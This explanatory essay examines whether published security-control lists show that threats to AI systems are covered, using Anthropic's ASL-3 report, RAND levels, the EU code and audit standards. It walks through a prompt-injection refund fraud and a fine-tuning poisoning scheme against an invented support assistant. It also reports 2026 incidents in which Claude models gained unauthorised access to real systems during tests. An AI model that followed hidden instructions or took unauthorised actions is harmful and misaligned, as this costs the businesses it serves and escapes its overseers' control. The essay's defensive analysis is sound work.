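# Do documented security controls show that threats to an AI system are covered?

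## How does listing security controls differ from showing that they cover threats?

A security control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a security failure. Examples include encrypting stored files, requiring a second step at login, and training staff each year to recognise fraudulent email. Organisations keep lists of their controls, and companies that sell AI systems publish these lists, attach them to contracts or send them to customers who ask about security. A customer who finds the expected entries on a list may well conclude that the system is safe from attack.

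A list of controls can't by itself show that threats are covered, because it describes only the defender's side. Whether an attack would succeed also depends on who the attackers are, what they want and how they get in, and a company can compile a long, accurate list without considering any of this. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) proposed threat modelling as an alternative to relying solely on conventional "best practice". Threat modelling examines the attacker's side and the defender's side together for selected data in a system. The resulting threat model is an account of the assets, actors and attack paths that a defence has to deal with. The guide is still a draft, but the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued it, said in January 2025 that it plans to finalise it.

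### The terms

NIST writes much of the security guidance that other organisations use. Its *Glossary* collects definitions from the agency's publications and warns readers not to treat them as "official" or "preferred". The warning is fair because the *Glossary* often gives several meanings for one word.

The most common definition under NIST's *security control* entry covers any safeguard "prescribed for an information system or an organization" to keep information confidential, protect it from tampering and keep it available to the people who need it. SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of controls, uses this definition. Because a safeguard only has to be "prescribed" to meet this definition, a control exists once somebody has required it, even if nobody has implemented it.

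NIST's entry for *threat* lists more than a dozen definitions, most of which cover any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, individuals or the nation through unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. That is too broad to match against a control. A usable description of a threat needs to name an actor, the asset they could harm and the path they would use. For example, "A criminal with a stolen staff password reads customer files through the remote login page" is specific enough to ask what would stop it.

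In that sentence, the criminal is the threat actor. NIST's *threat actor* entry defines the term as "an individual or a group posing a threat", which omits the actor's skill, resources and existing access, the things a defender most needs to know. The login page is the attack vector, the path by which the attacker reaches the asset. The *Attack Vector* entry in the IADC Lexicon, the drilling industry's glossary, reproduces a similar definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 27032, in which the path gives the attacker access to a computer or network server to do harm.

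The scope of a security claim is the set of systems, actors and conditions it applies to. A company may fairly claim protection against ordinary criminals but not foreign intelligence services, if it tells its customers so. Even within the scope, some risk always remains after security measures have been applied. NIST calls this *residual risk*, and somebody has to decide how much of it is acceptable.

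Coverage is the claim that, for every threat in scope, the controls reduce the risk to an acceptable level. NIST uses the same word to mean how many kinds of object an assessor examined, and how many of each, on a scale of basic, focused and comprehensive. An assessor whose work has "comprehensive" coverage in NIST's sense has examined the controls thoroughly, but may not have examined the threats at all.

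### Six claims that one entry can suggest

Suppose a supplier lists "multi-factor login", which means staff must give a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A customer could take that entry to mean any of the following.

1. The organisation has written the control down.
2. The design of the control suits its purpose.
3. The control is in place.
4. The control has worked over time.
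5. The control stops a capable attacker.
6. The controls together leave no threat in scope unaddressed.

These are separate claims, and multi-factor login is enough to show it.

A written rule can be poorly designed. For example, a policy might require a second login factor from staff who log in at the office but exempt those who log in from outside, where a thief is most likely to try a stolen password. An inspector could read this policy, but it does little about stolen passwords.

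A well-designed rule can also go unenforced. Change Healthcare, an American health-technology company owned by UnitedHealth Group, suffered a major breach in February 2024. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Witty (2024), testified to Congress that criminals had used compromised credentials on February 12 to enter a remote-access portal that had no multi-factor login. Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) reports that UnitedHealth required multi-factor login company-wide, and that experts at Change had published articles in 2022 urging the health industry to adopt cybersecurity measures. So neither ignorance nor a bad policy explains the open portal. Anyone who had checked UnitedHealth's written requirements in January 2024 would have found the right control.

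Installing a control does not show that it covers the threat either. *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access by Exploiting Default MFA* (2022), a joint advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, describes an attack on a non-governmental organisation that had multi-factor login. The attackers found an account that still had the default settings. According to the State of Oklahoma's *Alert (AA22-074A)* (2022), those settings let them enrol their own device as the second factor, after which the login system treated them as legitimate users. Industrial Cyber's *US security agencies reveal that Russian hackers breach MFA, PrintNightmare vulnerability* reports that the agencies told other organisations to disable inactive accounts everywhere and to look for settings that allow re-enrolment or that "fail open", meaning they let a user through when the second check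 is unavailable. This was arguably a fault of design rather than of operation, since the weakness lay in a default, but the entry "multi-factor login: yes" would have been accurate in either case.

A good operating record is evidence that a control ran, but it is weak evidence of how the control would hold up against a skilled attacker. Suppose a login system has run without a fault for a year, and every recorded login used two factors. Most of those logins were routine ones by employees. An attacker who builds a convincing copy of the login page can collect an employee's password and one-time code and pass both to the real page within seconds. The system would log this as another valid login.

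Even if a company adopted a login method that defeats this trick too, such as a hardware key that responds only to the genuine web address, an attacker could bypass the login page by coming in through a tampered software library. Login also doesn't limit what an intruder can do later. The attackers in the 2021 case went on to use PrintNightmare, a flaw in the Windows print service, to run their own code with system privileges.

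Evidence for the six claims tends to be harder to gather further down the list, but a later claim can be true even when an earlier one is false. For example, staff can run an excellent control that nobody has documented. The last claim differs in kind from the other five because it concerns the whole set of controls and the whole set of threats, so no amount of evidence about single controls is enough to establish it.

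Under NIST guidance, assessors should find out how far security and privacy controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. The announcement of NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) warned that control assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork". Auditors similarly distinguish design effectiveness (whether a control would meet its objective if people operated it as described) from operating effectiveness (whether it worked as described over a period). But NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* ties the desired outcome to the security and privacy requirements for the system and the organisation. If nobody wrote a requirement about a threat, a careful assessor can pass every control without coming across it.

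### Coverage, stated simply

The full claim that controls cover threats has four parts. Let $T$ be the set of threats in scope and $C$ the set of controls. A relation $R$ pairs each control with the threats it acts on. Each pair $(c, t)$ in $R$ has a strength $s(c, t)$. For a preventive control, this is the share of attempts at threat $t$ that $c$ stops. The controls cover the threats if, for every $t$ in $T$, the residual risk is no greater than the acceptable level for $t$.

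A control's strength depends on the threat it is used against. Multi-factor login may stop nearly every criminal who bought a password online, but far fewer of those who run a live copy of the login page. Controls that detect or limit an attack need a different measure, since they reduce the damage rather than the number of successful attacks.

A list of controls also doesn't show how much protection they give together, because that depends on whether the same attacks defeat more than one of them. In an invented example, attackers make 100 attempts a year against two controls that each stop 90 per cent. If the controls fail independently, $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$ attempt succeeds. If every attempt that gets past one control also gets past the other, 10 succeed.

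A list of controls supplies $C$ and nothing else. When a supplier does add the other parts and leaves a threat with no control beside it, any reader can see the gap. The claim of coverage is more dangerous when it looks complete and is not, and this can happen in three ways:

- **A missing threat.** $T$ leaves out something that an attacker within the scope could do. Every threat on the list may have an adequate answer and the system may still fall.
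- **An unjustified link.** $R$ pairs a control with a threat although nobody has shown that the control stands anywhere on the attacker's path.
- **An unmeasured strength.** The control does act on the threat, but nobody knows how often it works, or against whom.

Showing that the list of threats is complete requires searching for further threats. Showing that a control addresses a threat requires explaining how it interrupts the attack, and showing how well it works requires trying the attack and counting how often it succeeds.

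### An invented example: the support assistant

In this invented example, a company runs a customer-support assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads documents that customers upload, sends email and issues refunds. The company occasionally fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on past support conversations.

The company's list has ten controls: encryption at rest, for stored files; encryption in transit, for data on the network; multi-factor login for staff; role-based access, which limits each account to what its role requires; logging; dependency scanning, which checks software libraries for known flaws; staff training; a yearly penetration test, in which hired testers attack the system; a filter on users' messages; and a questionnaire for suppliers.

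The system faces six threats, including prompt injection and poisoning. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them. Poisoning means tampering with training data or a model so that the model later misbehaves.

| Threat (invented example) | Controls that could prevent it | Controls that could detect or limit it |
|---|---|---|
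| Stolen staff password | Multi-factor login; staff training | Role-based access; logging |
| Compromised software library | Dependency scanning, for known flaws; supplier questionnaire, weakly | Logging |
| Prompt injection through a retrieved document | None | Logging; role-based access, if it narrows what the assistant may do |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | None | Logging, once the model misbehaves |
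| One customer extracting another's data | Filter on user messages; role-based access, if it governs the assistant's own searches | Logging |
| Dishonest employee | Role-based access | Logging |

The table leaves out the penetration test because testers find weaknesses that somebody else has to repair. Whether they would find these weaknesses depends on what the company hired them to attack. The table also leaves out the two kinds of encryption because they mainly protect against a stolen disk and a tapped connection, neither of which is among the six threats. Encryption may still be worth paying for, since the list of threats may be too short.

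To carry out the injection, a fraudster could open an ordinary customer account and upload a receipt that contains, in white text on a white page, an instruction to refund the order in full and email a confirmation. The file travels over an encrypted connection, and the company stores it encrypted. The fraudster types "Please check my receipt", and the filter correctly finds nothing wrong. The assistant then opens the file, which the storage system decrypts as it should, and the model reads the hidden line with the rest. If the model follows it, the assistant issues the refund from its own account, which has permission to issue refunds, and the log records the payment correctly. Nobody has stolen a password or tampered with a library, and all ten controls have worked, but the company has still lost the money.

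Poisoning can get past these controls in the same way. Suppose a group of fraudsters holds many support conversations over several months. Each concerns a real grievance that ends in a refund, and each contains the same odd phrase. When the company next fine-tunes the model on its past conversations, the model may learn to connect the phrase with a refund. Encryption keeps the conversations intact, including the planted phrase. Role-based access keeps outsiders away from the stored training data, but the fraudsters didn't need access because the company collected their messages itself. The dependency scanner examines libraries and doesn't check what customers wrote.

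The company could still produce a table that has no empty cells but contains all three faults. If the security team listed the threats before the company began fine-tuning, the table would omit poisoning. If someone wrote "filter on user messages" beside prompt injection, the link would sound plausible but be unjustified, because the filter never examines the uploaded file. The same filter is relevant when a customer tries to talk the assistant into revealing another customer's data, but the company may never have counted how many such attempts the filter catches.

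### Why machine learning adds threats

Programmers of ordinary software try to keep instructions separate from data, and much security practice consists of guarding that boundary. A language model, however, receives the operator's instructions, the user's message and the retrieved document as one run of text. Developers can train a model to prioritize the operator, but this produces a tendency that sometimes fails, not a rule that the surrounding software enforces. The definition of an attack vector reproduced in the IADC Lexicon fits the receipt attack badly because it applies to an attacker who gains access to a computer or server, and the fraudster only used the upload button.

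A model's behaviour also comes from its training data rather than from code that somebody wrote, and it is stored in the model's weights, the numbers learned during training. A scanner can check a library's version number against a list of known flaws, but that method can't detect a harmful lesson spread across a few hundred innocent-looking training conversations. Role-based access determines who may open a file, but a model that has trained on the file, or has it in context while answering, may reveal some of its contents to someone who isn't allowed to open it.

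Controls can still address such threats. Public catalogues already describe many attack techniques against AI systems, and NIST's definition of a control is broad enough to include any measure against them. Some useful measures are older than language models. For example, the invented company could have an employee approve every refund above a small sum, as shops did long ago. This would limit the loss from both the doctored receipt and the poisoned phrase, but it is not among the ten controls.

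## What do AI developers' published security documents show?

A company like the one in the invented example would probably rent its language model from a developer, so it would depend on the developer's security as well as its own. Several large developers publish documents on how they protect their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an unusually full one, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It describes both the attackers Anthropic had in mind and the controls it chose, so a reader can check how well the controls address those attackers.

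Anthropic published the report under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. At the time, the policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, and the third level, ASL-3, had two standards. The deployment standard aimed to stop people from using a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security standard aimed to stop thieves from copying the model weights, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without Anthropic's filters and monitoring. Anthropic adopted both standards for Opus 4 as a precaution, although it hadn't established that the model needed either.

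### The attackers and the controls

In its security standard, Anthropic commits to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope are politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state-sponsored programmes when they use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excludes state programmes that target it specifically, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have or can request access to systems that process model weights.

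Anthropic excludes the targeted state programmes because it expects testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they can already do. This reasoning considers what a thief would do with the weights but doesn't address how likely the theft is. It also assumes that the weights stay with the thief. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post from about August 2025 on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, points out that a sophisticated actor could steal a model and then sell it, publish it or store it carelessly. Terrorists and criminals could then get the model without breaking into Anthropic.

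Anthropic considered six attack vectors. Four are ways for an attacker to get in: employees' devices, the supply chain, physical attacks on offices or staff, and cloud systems. The other two are privilege escalation, in which an attacker with limited access gains more, and exfiltration, which means moving the stolen data out.

Anthropic set "more than 100 new controls" against these vectors. Its launch announcement mentions "more than 100 different security controls", without the word "new". The number is very little evidence for or against coverage, because it depends on how finely the controls are divided, and because all of them could act on employees' laptops. Anthropic describes four controls at some length and summarises others by category.

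A table at the end of the security chapter matches measures to the requirements of Anthropic's own standard, such as threat modelling, security frameworks, audits and third-party environments. Anthropic records under "resourcing" that 5.2 per cent of its employees work on security or related tasks, where the standard anticipated 5 to 10 per cent. Under "threat modeling" it records that it identified attack vectors. Readers can use the table to check that Anthropic did something under each heading. But the table has no row for privilege escalation or exfiltration, so it could look the same if Anthropic had overlooked one of the six vectors when choosing its controls.

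### Rebuilding the missing table

The report's text contains some of the missing links between controls and vectors. In the table below, the middle column lists the controls that Anthropic explicitly ties to a vector, and the right-hand column is inferred from what the other measures do.

| Attack vector | Control that Anthropic ties to it by name | Other listed measures that seem relevant |
|---|---|---|
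| Compromise of employee devices | Binary allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run, together with malware detection | Hardware login keys; device health monitoring |
| Supply chain attacks | Change management: extra code reviews, signed changes, a responsible team for critical code | Dependency scanning; package verification; vetted hardware vendors |
| Physical attacks | None | Layered office security; guest management; secure destruction of media |
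| Compromise of cloud systems | None | Configuration standards; restricted storage locations; review of infrastructure changes |
| Privilege escalation | None | Two-party control; role-based access; session timeouts |
| Exfiltration | Egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave | Centralised logging; intrusion detection |

Three of the six vectors have a named control, but each control addresses only part of its vector. Anthropic says allowlisting and malware detection block "less sophisticated malware", but its device vector also includes phishing for passwords and laptop theft. Extra code review protects Anthropic's own repositories, but the supply chain vector also includes attacks on outside software libraries and cloud providers.

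Anthropic explains how its egress control is meant to prevent the theft of model weights, which are very large files. If the weights take up $W$ bytes and the network lets out at most $r$ bytes per second, removing them takes at least $W/r$ seconds. The control works if somebody notices the theft and cuts the connection before then. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up one terabyte and the theft takes a day to notice. At a limit of 100 megabytes per second, a thief could remove them in under three hours. At one megabyte per second, the theft would take more than eleven days, leaving ample time to stop it. The same entry on a list of controls could therefore describe a strong control or a useless one. Anthropic called its version "preliminary" and expected to reach sufficiently low limits "over time", but it published neither the limit nor the detection time.

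Two-party control has the opposite problem, because its purpose is clear but Anthropic doesn't say which attack vector it addresses. An employee who wants access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic explains that this makes one compromised account less likely to expose the weights. The control seems to address privilege escalation, although Anthropic never connects the two.

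This suggests that some of the gaps in the table are in the documentation, not the security. Anthropic also says that it consulted outside partners to check that its threat models were comprehensive, and that it used red teams to find missing controls. It may well have a complete internal mapping, but customers can't check it. Anthropic also wrote that it still had exceptions and bypasses to resolve, and that it wasn't declaring "total assurance" against the threats.

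Even a perfect mapping would help the company with the support assistant less than it might seem, because the ASL-3 security standard protects the model's weights, and the fraudster with the doctored receipt isn't after those. The deployment half of ASL-3 doesn't help either, since its filters concern weapons, and at launch they covered only biological ones. If a supplier answered the company's questionnaire with "more than 100 security controls", the answer would be true, but all six threats in the invented example would remain unaddressed.

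### Levels defined by the attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attack a system can probably withstand. Anthropic's standard cites the paper as guidance.

| Level | Attack to withstand | Rough resources behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
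| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

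RAND also recommends controls for each level, but it defines the level by the attackers a company should be able to stop. This makes a claim like "we meet SL3" much more informative than a claim to have at least 100 controls, because a theft can disprove only the first. The SL3 claim would be false if ten professionals with a million dollars could steal the weights within a few months.

Anthropic's levels have similar names to RAND's but use a different scale. Its list of actors in scope for ASL-3 looks much like RAND's for SL3, and both include organised crime. The main difference is that RAND includes insiders at SL3, while Anthropic excludes those closest to the model weights.

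### What the other developers claimed

By August 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined Anthropic in saying their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities. All four therefore needed to keep the weights away from extremists. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares what each company said about its security at that time.

Google DeepMind said it had implemented SL2, as its Frontier Safety Framework recommended. The newsletter's author found the claim entirely credible but considered SL2 inadequate, because it isn't meant to stop an organised criminal group. DeepMind's plans went up to SL4, which it reserved for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost.

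xAI said that its measures would prevent "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. On its face this is a stronger claim than DeepMind's, because non-state actors include large criminal syndicates. But xAI gave no evidence for it, and the author thought it very implausible.

OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but readers can't test that claim because it didn't say which kinds of attacker it thought it could withstand. The author guessed that its security was slightly above SL2.

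Meta is harder to compare because it had released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, so those weights did not need protection from theft. For a future model with critical risks, its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 called for strictly limited access and for protection against hacking as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. This standard requires effort but does not specify which attackers Meta must be able to stop, so Meta could meet it fully and still have the weights stolen.

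DeepMind's claim was the most modest of these and the easiest to believe. A company that claims a low security level tells its customers quite precisely what it can't withstand. But these claims date from 2025, and all of these companies have since released more capable models, which are presumably more attractive to steal.

### The dispute over insiders

Naming the attackers settles much less when readers disagree about who the names refer to. Anthropic ran into this problem with the word "insider".

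Until May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" to a footnote.

Anthropic gives the reasons in the changelog of its current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats the model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so they hardly change the risk. ASL-3 also addressed the danger of AI that can automate AI research. There, the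 company was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which doesn't require theft.

The newsletter's author found the exclusion dubious, partly because it probably applies to many employees. The stronger objection is that outsiders can gain an insider's access, for example by taking over the laptop of an engineer who has access to the weights. A company that can't withstand that engineer may not withstand criminals who take over the laptop, and Anthropic says that criminals are in scope. The objection has some force, but a hacked account is a somewhat different threat from a dishonest employee. The real engineer may notice strange activity on the account, and a hardware key or a second approver may stop an intruder who can't talk to colleagues in person. A mapping should explain how much these controls help. The author also presumed that Anthropic made the change because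 it couldn't meet the old standard, which is consistent with the timing but not proven by it.

A second argument concerned people outside Anthropic. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published a post there. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued as follows:

1. Anthropic says that it is protected against corporate espionage teams.
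2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres, so the weights are on machines that these companies own.
3. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, an espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to those machines.
4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights.
5. So Anthropic is probably breaking its own policy.

Habryka objected that the policy as written ruled out such a theft. He didn't think Anthropic was being especially reckless, and he put the chance that any of the three companies would consider the theft worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent.

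Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys its models and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 change addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, wrote that the change put the scenario out of scope. He doubted that cloud providers have teams whose job is to steal from partners, and said that security against most opportunistic attackers was enough for models at this level.

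Both replies depend on counting a cloud provider's executives as "insiders". Habryka objected that the policy appeared to use the word for Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the wider reading increased the excluded group from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky answered that he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He later explained that he had been thinking of authorised access all along, and that he regarded partners' staff as in scope if they can reach the machines but aren't authorised to access the weights. His reading of the exclusion is narrower than the policy's wording, which refers to access to *systems that process* the weights.

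The participants also disagreed about the fourth step. One pointed out that Amazon builds its servers so that its own operators can't log in to customers' machines, and that a security firm has reviewed the design. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of success. He had cited an Anthropic paper on the measures data centres would need to protect a model from the people who run them, and said most of those measures weren't yet standard practice.

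In the ASL-3 report, Anthropic says that partners who host its models must have multi-factor login, role-based access, audit logging, insider threat protections and several other measures. Both sides of this argument could accept every item on that list and still disagree about whether the measures work when the person giving the orders runs the data centre. I expect most customers who read "corporate espionage teams" to assume that the phrase includes the espionage teams of large technology companies, and Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by saying in one sentence whether it does.

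### Anthropic's 2026 policy and Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. Anthropic says in an appendix that it no longer defines protections for future models by "a specific list of controls", which it found "overly rigid". It now prefers to specify what kind of argument a developer should make and which actors that argument should address.

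Anthropic's new policy has a table of capability thresholds, and the higher thresholds involve stronger attackers. If a model could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that it won't make individuals and small teams much more dangerous, whether they use the product or steal the weights. If the model could help create new weapons of this kind, the argument also has to cover well-resourced teams, which would probably require security close to RAND's SL4. For AI that can automate research, the argument has to cover groups backed by top-tier states and malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic suggests SL4 here too, although RAND reserves SL5 for defending against a leading state's top-priority operations, and stealing such a model might well be one.

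These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. Its own plans are in a separate column. For the known-weapons threshold, it promises there to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls". The policy therefore lists most of the attackers in one column and most of the controls in the other, without showing which attackers each control is meant to stop.

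Anthropic intends its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, to give more of the reasoning. For each threat model, a report must discuss how effective the protections are and how much risk remains. This is close to the previous section's definition of coverage, but Anthropic uses "threat model" to mean a way an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe, such as weapons production. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic placed the security of model weights under that heading. This usefully links the controls to a harm, but not to an attacker's path into the network.

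Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 has an appendix on weight security. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the protections are meant to cover cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage. Sophisticated insiders and states with new attack chains remain out of scope, and Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently withstand them. Anthropic therefore still uses the two terms at the centre of Habryka's dispute. The appendix lists ten controls, including egress limits, two-party approval and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted them, and because public readers can't tell which six, they can't rely fully on any of the controls.

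Other parts of the August report are much more specific than a list of controls. Anthropic published how much of the traffic from its internal use of AI models its monitors examine. One monitor covers all the extended reasoning from common agent software, while another samples only 0.2 per cent of certain other traffic in which models use tools. If a monitor picks requests independently at that rate, the chance that it samples at least one of 100 suspicious requests is $1 - 0.998^{100}$, or about 18 per cent. For 1,000 requests it is about 86 per cent. The monitor may still fail to recognise a suspicious request that it samples, but readers can use these figures to begin to estimate the strength of the control, which they couldn't do from the entry "internal monitoring" alone.

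The report also disclosed that a documented control had not been running on contractors' traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on this traffic until April 2026. The blogger's commentary adds that about 50,000 people were involved, and that the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The filters were the central deployment measure in the ASL-3 report, and a customer who read that report in 2025 would have had no reason to suspect that some traffic was unfiltered.

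In a separate incident in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including one that Anthropic hadn't made generally available. They had access for about two weeks, although nobody reached the weights. Under a security standard that defines the weights as the asset to protect, this could count as a success, even though unauthorised people were using the model.

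Anthropic disclosed all this either by choice or because it had committed to do so. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. The policy requires outside review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it.

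### The AI system as an attacker

Every threat actor in the ASL-3 security standard is a person or a group of people, but incidents in 2026 showed that AI models can also take unauthorised actions themselves. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security evaluations. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. In all of these cases, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure their abilities.

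Anthropic had named the AI system as a possible actor well before then, though not in its list of people who might steal weights. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 dealt specifically with harm that results largely from the model's own actions. A later Anthropic risk document describes models that powerful organisations use heavily, for example to write critical code, and that might exploit their position. The July 2026 policy goes further and refers to insiders as "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

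Anthropic had therefore included the actor, but it had described a different threat most fully. Its policy deals with sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely, especially inside organisations that depend on the model. In the incidents, models under test reached the systems of outsiders who had no part in the test. As the blogger observes, the August Risk Report also has no separate chapter on offensive hacking. Yet the incident at the British institute was the main reason Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

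Under the 2025 definition, an insider who can reach systems that process model weights counts as sophisticated, and sophisticated insiders are outside the scope of the security standard. If AI systems count as insiders, an AI agent with that access would also be out of scope.

### European rules

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, providers of high-risk systems will have to keep technical documentation that includes the "cybersecurity measures put in place". A provider could meet that item with a list of measures, but the Act separately requires high-risk systems to resist attacks such as data poisoning.

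The EU AI Act requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Under Measure 6.1, a developer defines a security goal that specifies the threat actors its protections are meant to withstand, including outside non-state groups and insiders. Under Measure 6.2, it implements protections that meet the goal. The code lists specific protections, but a developer may replace many of them with others that achieve the same objective. Its provisions on insider threats also cover models that copy themselves to outside systems or commit sabotage. The ASL-3 list of threat actors did not include such models.

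The two measures require a developer to say whom it is defending against before it says how, so OpenAI's 2025 statement that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks wouldn't be enough. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by demanding documents from developers.

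Even so, a developer could satisfy the wording of Measure 6.1 with a list of actors like Anthropic's, which would lead to the same dispute about cloud providers. The code also calls for protections that together meet the goal, but it doesn't require a public table showing which protection acts on which attack path. The Commission can ask to see the reasoning that connects protections to attack paths, but customers generally can't, so they have to look for other evidence, such as the audit reports and certificates that developers offer alongside their lists.

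## What do audit reports and management certificates establish?

Customers who ask an AI supplier for proof of its security usually receive an audit report, a certificate or both. Both add an outsider's check to the supplier's own list. A customer can't see whether a supplier closed the accounts of everyone who left in March, or whether its login system required a second factor all year, but an auditor can ask for the records and check. Auditors are therefore well placed to establish that controls exist and kept running. Whether customers can also learn anything about threats from the auditors' work depends on how the auditors chose what to test.

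### From an objective to a test

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American listed companies, who follow its standard *AS 2201* when they examine the controls that keep a company's accounts accurate. The standard concerns financial reporting, but it describes the auditor's method in detail, and security auditors apply the same two tests of effectiveness.

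An auditor under AS 2201 starts with the financial statements and works down to the controls. For each important account, the auditor asks "what could go wrong?" and looks for the points where an error or fraud could enter. Often the best way to find them is a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's books, using the same documents and software as the staff and asking them questions. The auditor then tests the controls that address the risks. The auditor does not need to test controls that could fail without seriously distorting the accounts.

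The same method would work on the invented support assistant. The objective might be "the assistant pays refunds only to customers who are owed them". An auditor following one refund would see a customer upload a receipt, the assistant open the file, the model read it and the payment go out. A careful auditor might ask what would happen if the receipt contained instructions, and so identify prompt injection as a risk without special knowledge of attacks on AI. The auditor would next look for a control against it, find none among the company's ten, and report a gap. An auditor who started from the list of controls could test all ten without ever considering that risk.

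### Design and operating effectiveness

Under AS 2201, an auditor judges whether a control would meet its objective if competent people with the necessary authority performed it as designed. The auditor then judges whether the control works as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence. The PCAOB defines a control objective as a specific target against which to evaluate controls.

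A control can pass the test of operation but still fail the test of design. Suppose an auditor judges the invented company's filter on users' messages against the refund objective. According to the records, the filter ran on every message customers typed for a year, and it blocks the auditor's test messages, so it has operated as designed. But the fraudster's instruction arrives inside an uploaded file, which the filter never reads, so even perfect operation wouldn't meet the objective.

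If the company had written the objective as "we filter users' messages", the same filter, with the same records, would pass both tests. AS 2201 treats a missing control as a design deficiency only if it is necessary to meet the objective, so whoever writes the objectives largely decides which gaps an audit can reveal. Financial auditors have some protection against this, because the aim of accurate accounts is fixed and the standard lists the basic ways an account can be wrong. Security auditors have no equally settled list of the ways an AI system can fail.

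The strength of an audit also depends on the evidence behind it. AS 2201 ranks the usual tests, from weakest to strongest, as asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own to conclude that a control is effective. Even performing the control again is weak evidence that it would stop a skilled attacker, since an auditor who types a few forbidden messages into a filter learns little more than that the filter is on.

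Auditors also work from samples, which reveal common failures much better than rare ones. Suppose an auditor checks 25 staff accounts for multi-factor login. If 5 per cent of accounts at a large company lack it, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is $1 - 0.95^{25}$, or about 72 per cent. If a single account out of 1,000 lacks it, the chance is only 2.5 per cent. Financial auditors can often accept this because one wrong invoice rarely distorts a company's accounts, and under AS 2201 a control can be effective despite some deviations. Attackers, however, look for the exception, and the criminals who broke into Change Healthcare needed only one portal without multi-factor login.

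### The documents that buyers receive

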